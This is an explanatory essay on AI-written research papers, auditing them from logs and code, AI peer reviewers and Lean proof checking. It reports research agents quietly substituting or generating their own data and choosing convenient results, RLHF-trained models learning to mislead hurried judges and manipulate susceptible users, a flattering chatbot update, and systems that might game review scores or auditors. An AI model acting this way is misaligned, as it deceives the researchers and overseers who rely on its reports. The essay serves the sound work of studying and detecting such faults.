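Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used better-informed judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the research questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the answers were not online. One question concerned the personas a language model can adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike those it was built for. For each question, an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's manuscript as they would a conference submission.

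The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of hours of computation, but their research judgement was poor. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A second run on one of the questions, with a different model and different software, failed in much the same ways.

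These judges may have been too harsh, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers are also a very small sample. But blind review at conferences has weaknesses too. NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, and Kirgis and colleagues cite the finding that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

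The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yamada's team also thought that none of its papers met the main-conference standard, which the judges in the second study applied. Those judges had worked on the same questions for months, so they could see when an experiment didn't answer one of them.

Neither study measured how often referees catch false statements. Kirgis's team read the agents' logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had dropped attractive claims that tests contradicted, and they answered criticism by adding caveats. The papers were apparently honest but had so many qualifications that the judges found it hard to see what the agents had done.

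### Four faults that a paper can hide

Other AI-written papers have contained false numbers. Joeran Beel and colleagues tested an earlier version of The AI Scientist. Coding errors ruined five of its 12 experiments, and four of the seven papers it completed contained wrong or invented results, as summarised in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A University of Tokyo group that built a similar system lists fabricated descriptions and misread results among the risks it encountered during development (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025, *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*).

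In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for subtler faults, which arise while a system is working and may not show in the paper it produces. They tested a newer version of The AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a problem to ensure that it was not in either system's training data. A program had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

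The first fault is choosing convenient test data. Luo's team gave each system a list of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, with scrambled names, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, regardless of which they were, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist chose fairly evenly among five levels of difficulty, with 18% of its choices from the easiest level. When it also had the best earlier score for each dataset, that share rose to 47%. A reader of the paper sees only the four chosen datasets and can't tell which 16 the system passed over.

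The second is letting the program learn from the data meant for testing it. To detect this, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data. A program that had perfectly learned the true rule would score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would be a sign that it had learned from the test data. Neither system did this. But The AI Scientist reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It had replaced the data with a smaller selection or with data it had generated itself, and its papers did not always mention this. A referee who didn't know about the reversed answers could not have noticed that these scores were impossible for the data Luo's team had supplied.

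The third fault is reporting whichever measure of success looks best. Luo's team gave the systems two equally good measures and arranged the errors to make one look worse than the other. They found no sign that either system picked the better-looking one. The order of the measures in the instructions mattered more. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs when that measure came first. When the colour-based measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs.

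The last fault is trying many methods on the test data and reporting only the best result. If 20 programs guess at random on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, they will average 50 correct answers, but the best will typically get about 59. A paper that describes only that program will seem to show modest success. Luo and colleagues showed each system five finished experiments ranked by their results during development, then swapped the test scores so that the worst-ranked experiment had the best score. The swap increased how often The AI Scientist selected that experiment from 0% to 49%, and how often Agent Laboratory did from 1% to 10%.

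Miyai and colleagues object that these were early systems without modern coding tools, which is a fair reason not to apply the percentages to current systems. The objection matters less for the next part of Luo's study, on what a checker needs to see.

### With and without the work records

For each fault, Luo's team assembled 200 AI research projects, half of which had it. Where a fault was too rare, they added it by hand, for example by changing the code so that test data leaked into the training data, and altered the logs to match. People then labelled every project. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, audited each project using written rules for each fault, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

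| Fault | Detection rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with work records | False alarm rate, paper alone | False alarm rate, with work records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient test data | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the winner | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. It was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the work records, it was right 74.0% of the time. These figures come from the December 2025 preprint. According to Liu and colleagues, the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 gives 53.7% without the work records and 81.5% with them.

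No human referees took part, so the study doesn't show that people would do equally badly with the paper alone. A specialist or a stronger model might find some of the results suspicious. Unlike referees, the auditor knew which fault to look for. The hand-made faults may also have been easier to find in the records than natural ones.

The result agrees with Carlisle's experience with clinical trials, where he found false data far more often once he had the spreadsheets. Carlisle examined real submissions but had only his own opinion of which ones were false, while Luo's team knew the right answers but worked with artificial projects. A spreadsheet also differs from a log, because it contains the data an author says they collected, whereas a log contains the steps of the research, including experiments left out of the paper.

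A false alarm rate of 30% is still high. If only 2% of projects were faulty, as in the earlier examples, about 5% of the auditor's flags would be correct. If half were faulty, which is plausible given Beel's results, 72% would be correct. An auditor like this one is therefore more useful for AI-run research than for ordinary submissions, provided somebody reads the code of the flagged projects.

### Training on human approval

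Schön and Stapel wanted their papers to succeed and learned what referees liked. Developers commonly train language models on human approval, which may have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If people can't tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one, the training rewards both.

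In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, rewarding outputs that a stand-in for human judgement approved. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct. The training made the outputs more convincing but no more accurate. The share of incorrect outputs that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

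The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or one-sided evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests a hurried person would try. Nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. The models were small even for 2024, and the short time limit probably enlarged the effect, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

Later work supports the same conclusion. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues reported in late 2024 that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate them. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behaved normally with the rest. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot flatter its users, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the problem.

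Developers can also reward answers that are easy to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much weaker model could verify. People with little time also became better at judging the solutions. But the strong model gained less accuracy than it did when the team trained it only to give correct answers.

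The same danger exists if developers train research systems on reviews. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that training with a reliable automatic judge of research could drive quick progress. If the judge is unreliable, a system could learn to get higher scores without doing better research. Miyai and colleagues already list gaming review scores among the risks of their system. The grievance studies hoaxers did something comparable when they improved their papers by following referees' advice.

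### AI reviewers

Referees now often use language models too. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that models had substantially changed or written between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at several AI conferences. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that the detection company Pangram Labs had classified about 21% of the reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference as fully AI-generated. That would be roughly 16,000 of about 76,000 reviews. Pangram sells the software that produced this figure, and nobody can check most of the classifications against what the referees did.

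Some conferences use AI reviewers openly. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence obtained an AI review for each of its 22,977 main submissions (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*).

Developers often measure an AI reviewer by how well it predicts a conference's decisions. Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer built into The AI Scientist this way and concluded that it performed about as well as people. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, the same as a human committee's, although the two made opposite mistakes.

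| | Papers rejected by the conference that it would accept | Papers accepted by the conference that it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Human committee, compared with another committee | 17% | 52% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer, on papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% |

An AI reviewer that would accept half the papers that conferences rejected is a poor filter, even if its average accuracy appears similar to that of human reviewers. However, the comparison uses different conferences and years, and it treats each conference's decision as correct, even though those decisions are erratic.

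Kim's team assessed the individual criticisms in peer reviews rather than the verdicts. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals for which the original referees' reports and an early version of the manuscript were public, and had three AI reviewers review those manuscripts. Forty-five scientists then spent a total of 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviewers. They asked whether each one was correct, then whether it mattered, then whether it came with enough evidence.

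The AI reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of the three questions, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated referee of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than those referees, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no referee had mentioned. One AI reviewer examined a paper's source code and showed that a central calculation would fail on certain inputs, a check that volunteer referees seldom have time for.

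The scoring probably favoured the AI reviewers. Kim's team limited them to five criticisms each and told them to quote evidence, whereas human referees made almost nine on average, including small suggestions, and wrote for an editor who could ask questions. The scientists also found 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews but not in the human ones, such as ignorance of a subfield's conventions and exaggerating minor problems. They did not measure what any of the reviewers missed. All 82 papers were later published, and the AI reviewers didn't have to ask whether an experiment had taken place.

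In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and ran the papers through language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. The BMJ's referees had found, at best, about a third of the errors they were tested on, but the papers and errors were different, so the figures aren't comparable. Litvak's first set of errors proved too easy for the models, so he made the later ones harder.

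Together, the systems found 93 of the errors. The seven they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. Omissions are harder to notice than errors in the text. In one case he had removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported everything they measured. No system flagged this, though a careful referee might have.

AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors as each other, and so do human referees. All 11 systems in Litvak's ranking missed the same error seven times in 100. If they had missed errors independently, this would have happened only about once in 6,500. In Kim's study, 21% of the criticisms from pairs of AI reviewers overlapped, compared with 3% for pairs of human referees, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second referee would.

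Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 for each, and at most 71 matched planted errors. Some of the rest may be correct, because the original papers also had faults, but an author or editor would have to check them all. Litvak worked alone and used language models to help create the errors and to decide which comments matched them. He checked only some of the results by hand.

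Long lists of criticisms can be a problem in AI reviews. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviews mentioned many of the faults for which the human judges rejected the papers, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave the serious faults and the minor complaints similar weight. Authors can also deceive AI reviewers into approving unsound papers.

Liu and colleagues worry that these developments will reinforce each other. AI makes papers easier to produce, so submissions increase. Tired referees then pass more of them to AI reviewers, and authors start writing papers to suit those reviewers. In their mathematical model, a research community can get stuck in this state even if everyone would prefer careful review. The model uses illustrative figures, so it describes a possible mechanism and doesn't forecast what will happen at any conference.

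### How far the comparison with fraud goes

A finished paper by an unreliable AI system presents a reader with much the same problem as one by a dishonest person. The text is fluent and the tables look normal, but the experiments may not have happened as described. However, the two papers are produced differently, in ways that affect what a checker can do.

The first difference is that Schön deleted his raw data and Stapel kept his supposed participants out of his colleagues' sight, whereas Agent Laboratory left evidence in its log. In Luo and colleagues' tests, it replaced the supplied data with data of its own. The paper omitted the reason, but anybody who opened the log could find the substitution and the stated reason, which was to make training faster. AI systems may not always leave such clear records, especially if developers train them to satisfy an auditor who reads the logs.

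AI systems can also produce far more papers than a person can. Yoshitaka Fujii faked 172 papers over almost two decades. One copy of The AI Scientist, at 15 hours and $140 per paper, could write that many in about 108 days for about $24,000. But copies of one system tend to repeat the same mistakes, so once someone finds a fault, others can search for it in everything the system has produced. This is much harder to do for thousands of individual researchers, who each have their own habits.

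In the earlier calculation, the main harm from a false alarm was to an honest author. A false alarm about an AI system's result usually wastes only the time needed to check it, so checking is worthwhile even when the chance of a fault is fairly low. This changes if a person has submitted the work under their own name, because the accusation then falls on that person.

Researchers can rerun a computer experiment, whereas nobody could remeasure Schön's lost devices. Rerunning the code shows whether it produces the reported numbers, but a program with an error will produce the same wrong numbers each time. Rerunning code also cannot check laboratory experiments or surveys, and the person who supplies the records may have edited them or withheld the failed runs.

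Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, shows how a mistake can survive in complete records. An ordinary program compared the numbers in AI-written reports with the results files and logs behind them. It flagged all 49 reports in which these disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three places, because the three matched. A language model from another company flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21 of them.

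In another test, however, Dong's model auditor had flagged 69% of correct scientific programs as faulty after eight readings of each. When Dong reworded the task to specify the exact step each program should perform, that share fell to 36%, but the share of faulty programs it flagged also fell, from 88% to 73%. Dong is an independent researcher testing his own auditing system, and the sample of 25 is small. The results still suggest using both methods, since the simple program raised no false alarms where the two ran side by side, and the model found errors that the simple program could not.

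### What a Lean proof guarantees

Mathematics allows a much stronger check, because a proof needs no data from the outside world. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. A small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, the accepted axioms and results it has already checked. The outcome doesn't depend on whether the author is honest, famous or human, or on whether anyone finds the argument persuasive.

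AI systems can now write proofs faster than people can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model that was not available to the public, and described the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that the results without them could contain errors. If a specialist needed two working days to referee each manuscript, refereeing them all would take one person about six years.

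When a manuscript includes a Lean proof, referees can leave the individual steps to the computer, but they still have to check what it proved. The formal statement can differ from the theorem described in English. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it defines 2 − 3 as 0, and a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction may misread a formula. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such number exists. Contradictory conditions are much harder to spot in a long theorem with specialised definitions.

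An author can also add an unproven assumption as a new axiom, or mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry". Lean can list everything a proof assumes, so a referee can find both quickly. Comparing the definitions and the final statement with the English text takes expert knowledge, but is usually far less work than following the whole proof. This comparison is best done by someone other than the system that wrote the theorem and its translation, since one misunderstanding could affect both.

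Lean cannot check whether a theorem is new or important, or whether the manuscript credits the people whose ideas it uses. It is also little use for checking most of the research in this history. It could confirm that the averages in Fujii's tables followed from his list of patients, but not that the patients existed.
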